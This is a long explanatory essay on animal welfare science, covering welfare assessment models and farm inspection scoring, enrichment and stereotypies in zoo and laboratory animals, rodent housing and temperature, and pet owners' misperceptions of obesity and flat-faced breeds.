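This mare would have passed a check of her rations, so the model has already been useful. But it doesn't give her an overall grade. Mellor and colleagues see no way to determine how much one feeling outweighs another, and they rejected numerical grades from the start because numbers would suggest more precision than such judgements have. The 2020 version does include a score from 4 to 12 for friendly contact with people, but they call it only a guide for comparing the same situation over time.

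Panels of experts have been less careful, turning the grades into scores and using them to rank very different practices, including 14 ways of controlling rodents. These scores only put cases in order. The step from 1 to 2 may be much smaller than the step from 7 to 8, so it is hard to say what an average means. Panels also often score a procedure from its written instructions, which can differ a good deal from what happens to the animals. No published test seems to have checked whether a second panel would reach the same scores. A ranking built on the model may therefore depend mostly on who sat on the panel, though the model is still a good way to notice that a mare is probably lonely.

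### Checking the barn or checking the cow

The sharp edge on the mare's door illustrates a choice between two kinds of measure that anyone writing a standard has to make. Resource-based measures cover what the keeper gives the animal, such as floor space or drinkers. Animal-based measures cover signs in the animal itself, such as lameness, wounds or fear of people.

A good standard needs to measure both the resources animals are given and the animals themselves. Resources are quick to check. Two inspectors with a tape measure will usually agree, and a farmer who fails knows what to change. But the same stall may suit one herd and injure another, depending on the size of the cows and how well the farmer keeps the bedding. Looking at the cows shows whether the stall suits them, and it allows a fair comparison between a herd at pasture and one indoors. It also takes longer and depends more on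 the observer, and by the time a cow limps she has already come to harm. For the pigs that breathe ammonia without distress, a gas meter is a better early warning than their behaviour.

In practice, inspectors focus mainly on resources. Lin, Mullan and Main (2018), in *Use of welfare outcome information in three types of dairy farm inspection reports*, analysed 449 reports from the assurance scheme that covers most British dairy farms. They found that 96.5 per cent of the assessors' comments concerned resources and 2.8 per cent the condition of the cows. When the researchers asked 35 assessors how they would judge whether cattle had enough access to feed, most said they would measure the feeding space, and only three mentioned the animals' body condition.

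Thirty-seven of the farms also had organic inspections, in which the assessor checked 20 cows for lameness, coughing, thinness, skin damage and swollen hocks. Lin and colleagues found no relation between whether a farm had broken any rule and whether any of its cows had one of these problems. On these farms, then, a farmer's compliance was no evidence that the cows were well. But the sample was small and the comparison crude, since a farm with one lame cow counted the same as a farm with ten, so the result doesn't show that the rules do nothing.

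### How drinkers came to outweigh lameness

Welfare Quality, a large European research project, tried to base a standard mainly on observations of the animals while still giving each farm a single overall rating. Under its protocol for dairy cows, published in 2009, an assessor takes about thirty measurements and converts them into scores from 0 to 100 on criteria such as absence of prolonged hunger, prolonged thirst and injuries. These scores are combined into scores for four principles: good feeding, good housing, good health and appropriate behaviour. The principle scores determine which of four classes the farm falls into.

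The designers did not want a farm to make up for lame cows with comfortable bedding, so they gave poor scores extra weight. For a principle with two criteria, such as good feeding, the rule works like this:

Principle score = lower score + w × (higher score − lower score)

If w is 0.5, the result is an ordinary average. The smaller w gets, the more the worse score counts.

In an invented example where w is 0.25, a farm feeds its cows well and scores 90 for hunger, but it has too few drinkers and scores 10 for thirst. Its score for good feeding is 10 + 0.25 × 80 = 30, whereas an average would be 50. It scores 60 for housing, 40 for health and 35 for behaviour. To reach the second-highest class, "enhanced", a farm needs more than 20 on every principle and more than 55 on at least two. This farm has only one score above 55, so it is classed only as "acceptable".

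The farmer now installs more drinkers, and the thirst score rises to 100. The good feeding score becomes 90 + 0.25 × 10 = 92.5, and the farm moves up to "enhanced". The cows are still as lame and as afraid of people as they were. The protocol assesses thirst by checking the drinkers, so there may have been no thirsty cows in the first place.

Something similar happens with real farms. De Vries and colleagues (2013) tested how changes in individual measures affected dairy herds' combined scores, and found that a few measures, including drinkers, had a disproportionate influence on the overall class. Heath and colleagues (2014), in *Navigating the iceberg*, looked for a shorter version of the protocol and found that the water criterion alone could predict most farms' class.

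This result could be defended on the grounds that dairy cows need a great deal of water, and the designers meant a serious shortage to lower a farm's class. But they almost certainly didn't mean drinkers to matter more than lameness, and a farmer who wanted a better class as cheaply as possible would probably improve the drinkers before treating the lame cows. The separate scores show the lameness that the overall class hides, so an adviser who wants to help the cows should start with those.

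### What a standard preserves and what it freezes

Despite these faults, a written standard can pass knowledge from a few people who have studied cows to a farmhand who started last week. It also partly makes up for the communication gap, because if the standard states how many drinkers are needed, anyone can count them and find one missing without a cow having to complain. The standard stays the same when the farm changes hands or the milk price falls, although people may not follow it.

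A written standard also preserves its writers' mistakes, which worried the British government when it considered the Brambell report. In February 1966 the MP Sir Jocelyn Lucas proposed compulsory inspections and statutory minimum standards of space and comfort, so that every animal could stand, lie down and turn round (Hansard, 1966).

That August the agriculture minister, Fred Peart, declined to impose detailed standards for housing. He pointed out in a written answer in Hansard that the committee expected its judgements to need revision as knowledge improved. He did not think he could justify making farmers spend large sums on buildings to meet rules that might soon change. He promised codes of practice instead. Breaking a code would not be an offence, but it would count against a farmer on trial for causing unnecessary suffering.

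Peart had a point, because if Parliament had made the committee's heavy rectangular mesh compulsory, egg producers would have paid for a floor that hens turned out to like less than the fine mesh it replaced. The later pairing of freedoms with provisions partly solves this problem, because a government can revise a provision without changing the freedom.

But rules that are easy to revise can also be easy to put off. In the same answer, Peart rejected the committee's recommendation that calves should get roughage, saying nobody could enforce it, and offered farmers feeding advice instead. The law did not require fibre in calves' diets until the 1980s. Veal calves live for only a few months, so dozens of batches went to slaughter before then.

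## Enrichment and giving the animal control

An animal can have all the food, water and floor space that a written standard requires and still have nothing to do. Keepers try to remedy this with enrichment, which means changing a captive animal's surroundings to improve its welfare. A jungle mural in a monkey house is not enrichment if the monkeys can't climb it, eat it or hide in it, even if it pleases the keeper and the visitors.

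Enrichment can fail even when animals use it. Duncan and Pillay (2025), in *A Metric-Based, Meta-Analytic Appraisal of Environmental Enrichment Efficacy in Captive Primates*, describe feeding devices that reduced stereotypies in brown lemurs but increased them in Mona monkeys. Institutions have also played recorded rainforest sounds to gorillas, with good results in one study, mixed results in another and no detectable effect in a third.

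Duncan and Pillay combined 248 trials on 55 primate species to find out what usually works. They scored each measured outcome 1 if welfare significantly improved, −1 if it significantly worsened and 0 otherwise, then averaged the scores within each trial. For example, if monkeys with a new feeder showed less abnormal behaviour and more friendly contact, were as active as before, and fought more, the trial would score (1 + 1 + 0 − 1) ÷ 4 = 0.25. The overall average was 0.22.

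| Type of enrichment | Average score |
|---|---|
| Training | 0.35 |
| Puzzles and other mental tasks | 0.31 |
| Feeding methods | 0.30 |
| Changes to the enclosure | 0.26 |
| Company of other primates | 0.21 |
| Objects such as toys | 0.09 |
| Sounds | 0.02 |
| Contact with people, apart from training | −0.11 |

Toys probably score low because they do nothing on their own. Chimpanzees tend to lose interest in toys quickly, though less quickly if they can take them apart. Sounds have a similar weakness, since a monkey cannot affect a recording of a bird.

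The ranking is rough. The score for contact with people comes from only three studies, and the type of enrichment made a significant difference in only one of the team's two statistical models (p = 0.045). The scores also leave out effect size, so a large benefit counts as 0 if the study had too few animals for it to reach statistical significance. Researchers probably under-report harm. Almost none of the trials recorded any, but Duncan and Pillay found three case reports of primates that were put down after swallowed enrichment materials blocked or perforated their guts.

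### What a stereotypy indicates

Researchers often judge enrichment by whether the animal paces less. In *Can't stop, won't stop* (2004), Mason and Latham examined how reliably pacing and other stereotypies indicate poor welfare. They estimated that more than 85 million farm, laboratory and zoo animals performed stereotypies. Where other measures of welfare were available, about 68 per cent of the situations that caused or increased stereotypies also reduced welfare.

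But among individuals living in the same conditions, the pattern reversed. About 60 per cent of accounts linked more stereotypy with better welfare, and only about 20 per cent with worse. Similarly, a street full of umbrellas is good evidence of rain, but the people carrying them are drier than those without.

Mason and Latham suggest two ways a stereotypy might help an animal cope. The movement may supply some of what the animal is missing, as when a calf sucks on something that gives no milk, or the repetition itself may be calming, which they call a "mantra effect". They also suggest two reasons a stereotypy might continue after conditions improve. It may have become a habit, or captivity may have changed how the animal controls its behaviour in general, so that it has trouble stopping anything it starts. A bear that paces in an excellent new enclosure may therefore be showing the effects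 of its old one.

This makes quiet animals easy to misjudge. An inactive animal may be relaxed, bored, or in a state resembling depression, as *Doing nothing and what it looks like* (2020), a study of fattening cattle, points out. *Time-Budget of Horses Reared for Meat Production* (2020) found few stereotypies among crowded horses and suggested that the horses might have become apathetic, though the researchers could not test this. But pinyon jays, a social bird species, became less active when researchers housed them in pairs because they performed fewer stereotypies, and *Less activity means improved welfare?* (2024) interprets this as an improvement.

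Mason and Latham advise taking any stereotypy seriously as a warning, but never using it as the only measure of welfare or assuming that animals without one are doing well. They also advise against suppressing a stereotypy without dealing with its cause. For example, a collar that stops a horse from biting its stable door may take away the horse's only relief and hide the problem from its owner.

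### Carnivores that roam

Some species pace far more than others in similar zoos. In 2003 Ros Clubb and Georgia Mason of the University of Oxford compared field data on carnivores' home ranges (the area an animal normally uses), daily travel and hunting with zoo data on pacing and infant deaths. Species with large home ranges did worse, according to Scientific American's *Zoo Life Problematic for Peripatetic Carnivores*. Polar bears did worst. Their infant death rate averaged 65 per cent, and they spent 25 per cent of their time pacing in enclosures about a millionth the size of their natural range, the Associated Press (2003) reported.

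Kroshko, Clubb and colleagues (2016) replicated only half of this finding in *Stereotypic route tracing in captive Carnivora is predicted by species-typical home range*. They nearly doubled the original data on stereotypies and again found that wide-ranging species paced more. But in records of more than 25,000 births, they found no link between home range and infant deaths. They couldn't tell whether the original link to infant deaths had been a fluke or their own analysis had missed a real effect.

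Wide-ranging animals also differ from others in many ways besides the size of their range. They tend to be larger, for instance, and to walk further each day. Bandeli, Mellor and colleagues (2023), in *The welfare problems of wide-ranging Carnivora reflect naturally itinerant lifestyles*, tested a dozen such differences to see which best predicted trouble in captivity. The best predictor was a ratio:

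Distance travelled in a day ÷ distance once around the home range, treated as a circle

A red fox has a ratio of 1.17, meaning that each day it walks further than one full circuit of its range, a single patch that it knows thoroughly. A giant panda has a ratio of 0.04 because it uses a tiny part of its range at a time and moves on when the food is better elsewhere. Species with low ratios paced the most. Across 19 species, the ratio explained 63 per cent of the variation in how much time pacing animals spent pacing, or 44 per cent without the polar bear, an extreme case. Range size alone explained 18 per cent in a slightly larger sample.

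Species with low ratios also lost more young in their first year, but this link is weaker, and it is only statistically borderline when the polar bear is excluded. Almost 52 per cent of polar bear cubs born in zoos died before the age of one, compared with an estimated 45 per cent in the wild, even though zoo cubs are safe from starvation and predators.

Bandeli and colleagues suggest that these animals may need more control over where they go and when, more novelty, or more mental challenge, but their data cannot show which matters most. If control matters most, several connected enclosures with a choice of dens should help more than one larger enclosure. Some zoos already try all three, but nobody has yet compared how well they work. Kroshko and colleagues found that species that make long chases in the wild also paced more, which suggests that frustrated hunting plays some part. Meta-analyses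 suggest that feeding enrichment reduces pacing by about half on average. Bandeli and colleagues suggest that it may do no better because it doesn't address the underlying cause, but a zoo with a pacing bear would still have good reason to use it while looking for something better.

### Illness and death in ordinary rodent cages

Laboratories can test housing much more directly than zoos can, because they can put similar animals in different cages and compare them. The conventional cage for a mouse or rat is about the size of a shoebox and contains little besides food, water and bedding. *Conventional laboratory housing increases morbidity and mortality in research rodents* (Cait, Cait and colleagues, 2022) pooled data on 6,495 animals from 214 studies that compared conventional cages with ones that had extras such as running wheels, nesting material or things to explore.

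In most of these studies, researchers induced a disease and then measured how severe it became, for example by the size of a tumour. The animals in conventional cages became sicker, by 0.71 standard deviations for cancer, 0.72 for cardiovascular disease, 0.87 for stroke, 0.91 for signs of anxiety and 1.24 for signs of depression. The overall difference was 0.74 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.63 to 0.84). If the scores follow a bell curve, a random animal from a conventional cage would be sicker than a random animal from a better one about 70 per cent of the time.

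Animals in conventional cages also died sooner. In 38 studies with usable survival data, their risk of death at any given moment was 48 per cent higher. Their median survival was about 9 per cent shorter.

Many of the underlying studies were sloppy. Only about a third reported blinding, and only two explained how they had assigned animals to cages at random. Nine small studies reported effects so large that Cait and colleagues suspected publication bias, with similar studies that found weaker results going unpublished. The effect remained substantial when they corrected for this, and the data on deaths showed no sign of such bias, so the main conclusion is probably sound.

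It is much less clear what made the better cages better. In nearly half of the disease studies that the team could classify, the only addition was a running wheel, so much of the evidence may be about exercise. Two-thirds of the studies did not describe the conventional cage adequately, and the team could not identify which additions mattered most.

Cait and colleagues object to calling the better cages "enriched". Researchers usually regard the bare cage as normal and the improved one as the treatment. If the bare cage makes animals ill, it makes more sense to call it deprivation. According to the systematic review *Bored at home?* (2022), some housing that counted as enriched 25 years earlier, such as a cage with a cardboard tube, now only meets basic recommendations. Europe has required shelter or nesting material for laboratory rodents since 2010, but in 2022 the United States still did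 not.

### Mice in rooms heated for people

Laboratories usually keep mice at 20 to 24°C, which is comfortable for people in lab coats. Below about 30°C, a mouse has to burn extra energy to stay warm, and at normal laboratory temperatures it eats roughly 60 per cent more than it would at 30°C. In an experiment described in *A Neuronal Hub Binding Sleep Initiation and Body Cooling* (2018), eight mice had a cage with one end at 22°C and the other at 32°C. During the two hours after the lights came on, when mice settle down to sleep, they spent 73 per cent of their time at the warm end.

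Mice want different temperatures at different times, so turning up the heating won't always suit them. They like warmth when resting but show no clear preference when active. Warmer rooms can also make them fight more, and they can get too hot. In a 2025 experiment reported in *Diverging roles of TRPV1 and TRPM2 in warm-temperature detection*, mice preferred 31°C to either 34°C or 38°C.

Wild mice deal with cold by building nests. Gaskill, Gordon and colleagues (2012), in *Heat or Insulation*, measured how much nesting material it takes to make up for a cold cage. They put 216 mice, in groups of three, into pairs of cages joined by a tube. One cage was always at 20°C and contained between 0 and 10 grams of paper nesting material. The other was at a fixed temperature between 20 and 35°C, with no nesting material. The mice could get warm by moving to the second cage or by building a nest in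 the first.

Overall, the mice preferred temperatures of 26 to 29°C. They switched from seeking warmth to building nests at somewhere between 6 and 10 grams of nesting material. Some mice instead carried the paper through the tube into the other cage, though they did this less when there was a lot of it. Gaskill and colleagues recommend at least 6 grams per cage at normal laboratory temperatures, and perhaps 10.

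A nest has an advantage over a thermostat because the mouse can adjust it. The mouse can close the walls to sleep, open them when it gets too warm, and leave when it wants to run about. It can do this at any hour, without anyone having to notice that it is cold.

### Control as well as comfort

An animal has control only if its actions change what happens to it, so control requires more than having options. *Updating the Five Provisions* (2026) argues that options which all lead to the same result are not genuine choices, so a monkey with five levers that do nothing has no more control than a monkey with none. Being able to refuse is also a form of control. *The agency domain and behavioral interactions* (2023) gives the example of dogs that learn to rest their chins on a support to show that they are ready for a procedure. The dog must be free to withdraw its consent at any time, so the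 handler has to stop if the dog lifts its chin.

Animals with more control usually also get more of what they want, so it is hard to show that control itself does them good. Mineka, Gunnar and Champoux separated the two in 1986. They raised some infant rhesus monkeys with devices they could operate to get food, water and treats. Other monkeys got the same things at the same times but had no control over them. When the monkeys were several months old, those with control got used to a frightening mechanical toy sooner and explored an unfamiliar playroom more.

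Both sets of monkeys received the same treats, so the treats cannot explain the difference. This is the best kind of evidence that control matters separately from comfort. But the monkeys lived in only a few small groups, and infants raised without their mothers may respond differently from other animals.

Many animals will also work for food when they could have it free. In 1963 the psychologist Glen Jensen found that rats which had learned to press a lever for food often kept pressing it when there was a full dish of the same food in the cage. Later researchers found similar behaviour in many other species, although domestic cats mostly prefer the free food. This doesn't show that the rats enjoy being in control, because they may be keeping track of where food is available in case the dish runs out, which would be useful whether or not they enjoyed it.

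Recent reviews describe the value of control more confidently than these experiments justify. *A Reexamination of the Relationship between Training Practices and Welfare* (2024) links a reduced sense of control to declining health and frequent stereotypies. Englund and Cronin (2023), in *Choice, control, and animal welfare*, are more careful and propose research to better understand the psychological benefits.

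Giving animals control also has a practical benefit, whether or not they value control for its own sake. A keeper who gives dairy cows a mechanical brush they can operate doesn't need to know which cow itches or when. The cows' inability to tell the keeper what they need therefore matters less, and they can use the brush when no one is watching. But control only helps with things the animal can sense and cares about. Pigs do little to avoid ammonia, so a door to cleaner air might not protect their lungs. The keeper also still decides which options exist, and can remove the brush when it breaks or costs too much to run.

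### Whether better cages spoil experiments

Scientists have their own reason to keep cages bare. Mice kept in identical empty boxes should differ less from each other, so an experiment should need fewer of them. If the mice had a nest and a wheel, some might use them a lot and others not at all, which could make results noisier and harder for another laboratory to repeat.

In 2004, Wolfer and colleagues tested whether enrichment makes results more variable by running the same behavioural experiments in three laboratories on mice housed in standard or enriched cages. Enrichment did not increase variation between individual mice or the risk of conflicting results between laboratories. Cait and colleagues later found no significant difference in variability between conventional and better cages across the disease studies in their meta-analysis.

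Identical bare cages do not guarantee identical results. *Environmental Enrichment for Rats and Mice Housed in Laboratories* (2022), a review of reviews, describes an experiment in which Crabbe and colleagues tested several strains of mice in three laboratories with standardised care and procedures. Six of the eight outcomes still differed between laboratories.

A better version of the objection is that improved housing can change an experiment's result. Cait and colleagues give several examples. Epidermal growth factor helps rats recover from a stroke if they live in better cages, but not if they live in conventional ones. Some antioxidant effects of resveratrol, a compound studied for extending life, appear in conventionally housed mice but shrink or vanish in better-housed ones. A laboratory that changes its cages halfway through a series of experiments may therefore be unable to compare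 the later results with the earlier ones.

That justifies waiting until a project ends to change the cages, but not keeping bare cages indefinitely, because they affect the results too. Between 86 and 91 per cent of drugs that appear to work in animals fail in human trials, and some scientists suspect this is partly because the mice are cold, stressed and sedentary. Cait and colleagues do not claim to have shown this, and their data could not show it. But before testing a drug on people, its developers would want to know if it works only in animals from bare cages.

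### Trying out an enrichment

Keepers mostly choose enrichment by trial and error, as Duncan and Pillay note, and rarely have the staff or money for rigorous testing. But a simple trial can catch many mistakes. The keeper states what behaviour the enrichment should make possible, offers more than one way to do it, measures how much the animals use each option and how they fare, and removes whatever fails.

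Suppose a laboratory manager has 45 cages of male mice, three to a cage, in a room at 21°C, and wants to let them keep warm while they sleep. "Making the cages nicer" would be too vague an aim, because no result could show that it had failed.

The manager puts 8 grams of paper strips in each of 15 cages, a plastic hut in each of another 15, and nothing new in the rest. If every cage got both, nobody could tell which one had helped. The manager assigns the cages at random across the racks, since some spots are warmer than others.

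A technician measures use by recording where the mice sleep and scoring each nest from 1 (disturbed material with no clear nest) to 5 (a complete dome), as Gaskill and colleagues did. The technician measures welfare by weighing the mice and their food and looking for bite wounds. The technician can see which cages have a hut, but a second person can weigh the food without knowing which cage it came from.

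After four weeks, the invented results look like this:

| | Paper strips | Plastic hut | No change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cages where mice sleep in the nest or hut | 14 of 15 | 13 of 15 | – |
| Food eaten per mouse per day | 3.9 g | 4.5 g | 4.5 g |
| Cages with fresh bite wounds | 1 of 15 | 6 of 15 | 1 of 15 |

The paper seems to help the mice more than the huts do, though the manager would keep both if use were the only measure. The mice with huts eat as much as those with nothing, so the huts are probably not keeping them much warmer. They also fight more. Male mice living in groups sometimes guard a valued object, and a hut with one entrance is easy to guard. The mice with paper eat less while their weight stays steady, which suggests they are spending less energy on heat. If they had also lost weight, the manager would have needed to check for illness.

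The manager removes the huts, gives paper to all 45 cages, and checks a few weeks later that the wounds have healed and no new ones have appeared. Gaskill and colleagues found that nest building differed between the sexes and between strains, so the manager should run a small trial with the females or another strain too before ordering paper for them.

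## What affection does and fails to do for pets

Farmers and laboratories keep animals for purposes such as food and research, while most pet owners just want the animal to do well and keep them company. Pets are therefore a good test of how much goodwill can do for animals without much help from inspectors or written standards.

*PAW Mini Report 2025* (2025), from the British veterinary charity PDSA, covers a survey of 5,387 dog, cat and rabbit owners. Fifty-nine per cent said they got their pet for love or affection, far more than gave any other reason.

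### What affection secures

Affection is fairly good at securing the basics. The owners in PDSA's survey had registered 90 per cent of dogs and 85 per cent of cats with a vet. In Cats Protection's *CATS Report* (2026), only 7 per cent of cats were unregistered. When PDSA asked how owners would pay an unexpected vet's bill, most named insurance, savings, a credit card or their income. The shares who would give the animal away or have it put to sleep both rounded to zero. Pet owners routinely spend more on treating an animal than its market value, which would soon put a farmer out of business. Almost one in 20 have gone without heating to afford their pet's care, according to PDSA's *CHARITY WARNS* (2026).

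Owners also protect their animals from other people and from getting lost. If a stranger kicks a dog in the park, its owner will usually intervene. Eighty-two per cent of the dogs in the 2025 survey had a microchip, but the law requires one, so this isn't due to affection alone.

Owners reported these figures themselves, and a survey of pet owners leaves out people who have already abandoned their pets. Half of the owners also worried about affording a vet. Still, owners seem to stay attached to their pets despite considerable expense, and affection leads them to provide care even at night, when nobody is checking. Affection is less reliable at keeping the animal in good condition. An owner may not notice that something is wrong, may notice it without knowing that it is a problem, or may know and not want to change, and each case needs a different remedy.

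### Weight that owners do not see

British vets consider about 50 per cent of dogs and 43 per cent of cats overweight or obese, according to Pet Business World's summary of a report from the trade body UK Pet Food. Among owners surveyed for the same research in March 2024, 77 per cent thought their pet was a healthy weight and 4 per cent thought it needed to lose weight. If the vets are right, fewer than one in ten owners of overweight pets think their pet needs to lose weight.

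The vets' figure could be too high, because it is an estimate by 148 people who mostly see ill animals. But PDSA cites published studies that found up to 65 per cent of British dogs overweight. In the United States, vets who assessed individual animals in 2022 found 59 per cent of dogs and 61 per cent of cats overweight or obese (Association for Pet Obesity Prevention, *State of Pet Obesity in the United States*, 2022).

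Owners see their pets every day, which makes slow changes hard to notice. They probably also compare their dog with other dogs, and if half of those are overweight, an overweight dog looks normal.

Vets could correct this, but often they don't. In PDSA's 2025 survey, only 14 per cent of dog owners and 17 per cent of cat owners said that a veterinary professional had identified their pet as overweight. Some owners may have forgotten or not been to a vet recently, but that is unlikely to explain the whole gap between 14 and 50 per cent. Vets may also hold back because they worry about how clients will react. In the Association for Pet Obesity Prevention's *New Survey Data* (2026), 87 per cent of the veterinary professionals surveyed said this worry had at least once influenced how they discussed an animal's weight. Only 84 professionals took part, but the result is plausible, because an owner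 who loves a dog may hear "he's too fat" as an accusation, which can make it harder for a vet to say.

Owners who don't notice that their pet is overweight can check with a measurement that doesn't depend on their impression. Vets use a body condition score, which involves feeling for the ribs under the fat and looking for a waist from above. Owners can learn to do it in a few minutes, but in the UK Pet Food research only 7 per cent knew how to do it correctly, and only a quarter regularly weighed their pets.

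Owners who recognise that a pet is overweight often fail to slim it. Among American owners who had tried, about one in four dog owners and fewer than one in five cat owners told the association that the animal had reached a healthy condition and stayed there. Only 16 per cent of dog owners and 3 per cent of cat owners weighed the food. The association's founder, Ernie Ward, defends the owners, arguing that obesity is a disease and that cutting calories ignores how the body regulates its weight. He has a point, but an owner who guesses at portions can't tell whether the diet failed or the animal never ate less.

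### Breathing that seems normal for the breed

Some owners notice signs of illness and still don't think anything is wrong. Packer, Hendricks and Burn (2012), in *Do dog owners perceive the clinical signs related to conformational inherited disorders*, surveyed the owners of 285 dogs referred to a veterinary hospital in Hertfordshire, England. They asked how often each dog struggled to breathe and what noises it made in four situations, and turned the answers into a score out of 40. Then they asked whether the dog had a breathing problem.

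Thirty-one of the dogs had brachycephalic obstructive airway syndrome (BOAS), in which the shortened skull of a flat-faced dog leaves too little room for air to pass. Their owners reported frequent and severe signs, with a median score of 20. Yet 18 of these owners (58 per cent) said their dog did not have a breathing problem.

Eighteen is a small number, but these owners had taken their dogs to a specialist hospital, so they were hardly neglectful. They had also supplied the evidence that contradicted their own answer. Packer, Hendricks and Burn suggest that owners regard such breathing as normal for the breed. Someone whose previous pugs all snored may think of snoring as part of being a pug. "Normal" then means only that the breathing is common among pugs, and a dog that breathes this way may still not be getting enough air.

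*Great expectations, inconvenient truths, and the paradoxes of the dog-owner relationship* (Packer, O'Neill and colleagues, 2019) found the same pattern in a larger survey of 2,168 owners of pugs, French bulldogs and bulldogs. The owners commonly reported allergies, eye ulcers, infected skin folds and BOAS, and about a fifth of the dogs had already had surgery for problems related to their shape. Yet around 70 per cent of owners rated their dog's health as very good or the best possible, and only about 7 per cent thought their dog less healthy than average for its breed. The dogs' median age was between 2 and 2.5 years, so many of them would probably develop more health problems as they aged.

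These owners had already seen the signs, so asking them to watch more closely would not help. They needed someone to tell them what the signs meant, preferably before they bought the dog. Few buyers look for this information. In a survey by the charity Dogs Trust, reported by Vet Times (2026), only 29 per cent of owners had researched the breed before getting their dog, and 22 per cent had researched veterinary costs.

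### What the guilty look follows

Owners can also be confident that a dog feels guilty when it may not. Many believe that a dog knows when it has done wrong, because it looks away, lowers its head or tail, and flattens its ears. In 2009 the American psychologist Alexandra Horowitz tested what causes this "guilty look". Fourteen owners each told their dog not to eat a treat and then left the room. Horowitz either let the dog have the treat or took it away. She then told the owners, sometimes falsely, whether their dogs had eaten it. The owners scolded the dogs they believed had disobeyed and greeted the others warmly.

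Dogs that had eaten the treat showed the guilty look no more than dogs that had not, which suggests that the look does not express guilt. The dogs looked guilty when their owners scolded them, and scolding had a stronger effect on dogs that had done nothing wrong. The look is therefore better evidence of the owner's behavior than of what the dog has done.

The experiment tested only 14 dogs and doesn't prove that dogs never feel guilt. But it shows how a loving owner can misread a dog and keep misreading it. When an owner comes home to a chewed shoe and shouts, the dog may cower just because it is frightened, but to the owner the cowering seems to confirm that the dog knew better. An owner can test this by watching what the dog does before anyone raises their voice, which is roughly what Horowitz did.

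### Faces that people have chosen

Owners misread their pets, but people have also chosen which dogs to breed, partly for their faces. Breeding lets the stronger party reshape the weaker one to its own taste as well as decide how it lives, which is an unusual kind of power. Farmers also reshape animals when they breed chickens for fast growth, but they do it for money, while pet breeders mostly supply what animal lovers like to look at.

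In *The shape of suffering*, a report from the animal charity RSPCA, Brown, Bennett and colleagues (2026) list some of the results of selective breeding, including dogs with flattened faces, cats without tails, scaleless bearded dragons, and a goldfish variety called the bubble eye. Flat faces are the best-studied case in dogs. Besides obstructed breathing, flat-faced dogs have more eye disease than other dogs and tend to die younger. In *Veterinarians' attitudes towards the treatment and surgical management of brachycephalic dogs* (2026), a survey in Austria, more than 90 per cent of vets said they frequently saw difficulty breathing in flat-faced patients. Vets see more sick dogs than healthy ones, so this doesn't mean that 90 per cent of flat-faced dogs struggle to breathe. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that severity varies a good deal within a breed.

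Large eyes in a short face resemble a baby's, which probably explains much of the appeal. A dog can heighten the effect by raising its inner eyebrows, which makes its eyes look bigger. Waller, Peirce and colleagues (2013), in *Paedomorphic Facial Expressions Give Dogs a Selective Advantage*, tested whether this helps dogs in British shelters to find homes. An experimenter stood at each kennel for two minutes with one hand held out, and the team counted how often the dog raised its brows. Across 27 dogs, those that did it more left sooner. The best-fitting curve was:

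Days before rehoming = 114 × (number of brow raises)^−0.515

The predicted stay is about 50 days for a dog that raised its brows five times and 35 days for one that raised them ten times. Each doubling in the number of brow raises shortens the predicted stay by about 30 per cent. Tail-wagging, which people usually take as a sign of friendliness, went with a longer stay.

The evidence is suggestive at best. The team compared 12 characteristics with the dogs' length of stay, so one or two could easily have correlated with it by chance. None of the correlations would have been significant after a standard correction for multiple comparisons. The study was also observational, so something else about the dogs may have attracted adopters. Waller and colleagues add that adopters may have been responding to apparent sadness, since people raise the same part of the brow when they are sad.

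Some of the same researchers later argued that human preference had changed dogs' anatomy. *Evolution of facial muscle anatomy in dogs* (Kaminski, Waller and colleagues, 2019) found that a muscle that raises the inner eyebrow was uniformly present in the dogs examined but not in the wolves, and proposed that people had favoured dogs with expressive eyebrows during domestication. *Coyotes can do 'puppy dog eyes' too* (Cunningham, Shankar and colleagues, 2024) then reported dissections of ten coyotes, in which the muscle was well developed. Nobody bred coyotes to look appealing, so dogs may have kept a muscle that wolves lost. *'Puppy Dog Eyes' Are Associated With Eye Movements, Not Communication* (Bremhorst and colleagues, 2021) found that dogs raised their brows more when no person was present, and nearly always while moving their eyes. Human preference may still have helped the muscle persist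 in dogs, but it probably did not create it.

Breeders deliberately choose parents to produce flat faces, and kennel clubs write down how each breed should look. This makes it harder to judge an animal's welfare from its appearance, which is informative only if it changes with the animal's condition. A pug's round eyes and wrinkled forehead look much the same whether it is comfortable or short of breath. Selecting for a pleasing expression can therefore produce animals that look endearing regardless of how they feel. Brown and colleagues note that extreme features can also disrupt communication with other animals.

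Sounds may mislead owners in a similar way. Waller and colleagues mention earlier research on cats whose purrs contain something like a baby's cry, which appears to win them more care. An owner who gives in to that purr at every meal may be feeding a cat that has already had enough.

Owners therefore need some evidence that is not shaped by human taste. The rat grimace score described earlier is somewhat trustworthy because it falls when researchers give the rats a painkiller. The time a pug takes to recover its breath after a walk is a better guide to its welfare than its face.

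### Knowing and buying anyway

In PDSA's 2025 survey, 79 per cent of pet owners and 78 per cent of dog owners agreed that having a flat face harms a dog's welfare. The typical owner of a flat-faced dog in *Italians Can Resist Everything, Except Flat-Faced Dogs!* (2025) had owned a dog before, so the buyers are not all beginners. Some buyers probably accept that flat faces are harmful in general but expect their own dog to be an exception. Others want the face enough to take the risk, although the dog bears most of it. More leaflets are unlikely to change these buyers' minds.

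Breeders reply that the breeds should be kept and made healthier. Many flat-faced dogs breathe reasonably well, so breeders could test them and breed only from the best. In the usual test, an assessor listens to the dog's breathing before and after a few minutes of brisk exercise, then grades it from 0 (no signs) to 3 (severe). Proschowsky, Springer and colleagues (2025), in *Perception of dog health and attitudes towards BOAS grading among Danish owners*, describe this kind of test as a proposed way to improve the French bulldog, but point out that it depends on buyers demanding healthier dogs. Buyers who consider snoring normal have little reason to pay extra for a dog that passed.

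Health testing has limits even with willing buyers. A dog can pass a breathing test and still have bad eyes or a deformed spine. If only a few dogs in a breed are healthy, breeding from those few makes inbreeding worse. The breeder may then have to cross the dogs with another breed, which changes the look buyers wanted.

Norway's courts have had to decide when testing is enough to make breeding lawful. In 2020 the Norwegian Society for Protection of Animals sued the Norwegian Kennel Club, two breed clubs and six breeders, according to *To breed or not to breed that is the question* (2025), a legal analysis. The society relied on section 25 of the Animal Welfare Act, which forbids breeding that passes on genes harmful to an animal's physical or mental functions. In *Breeding of the Cavalier King Charles spaniel is a violation* (2023), the Supreme Court of Norway ruled that breeding cavaliers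 broke the law but that breeding English bulldogs under a specific programme did not.

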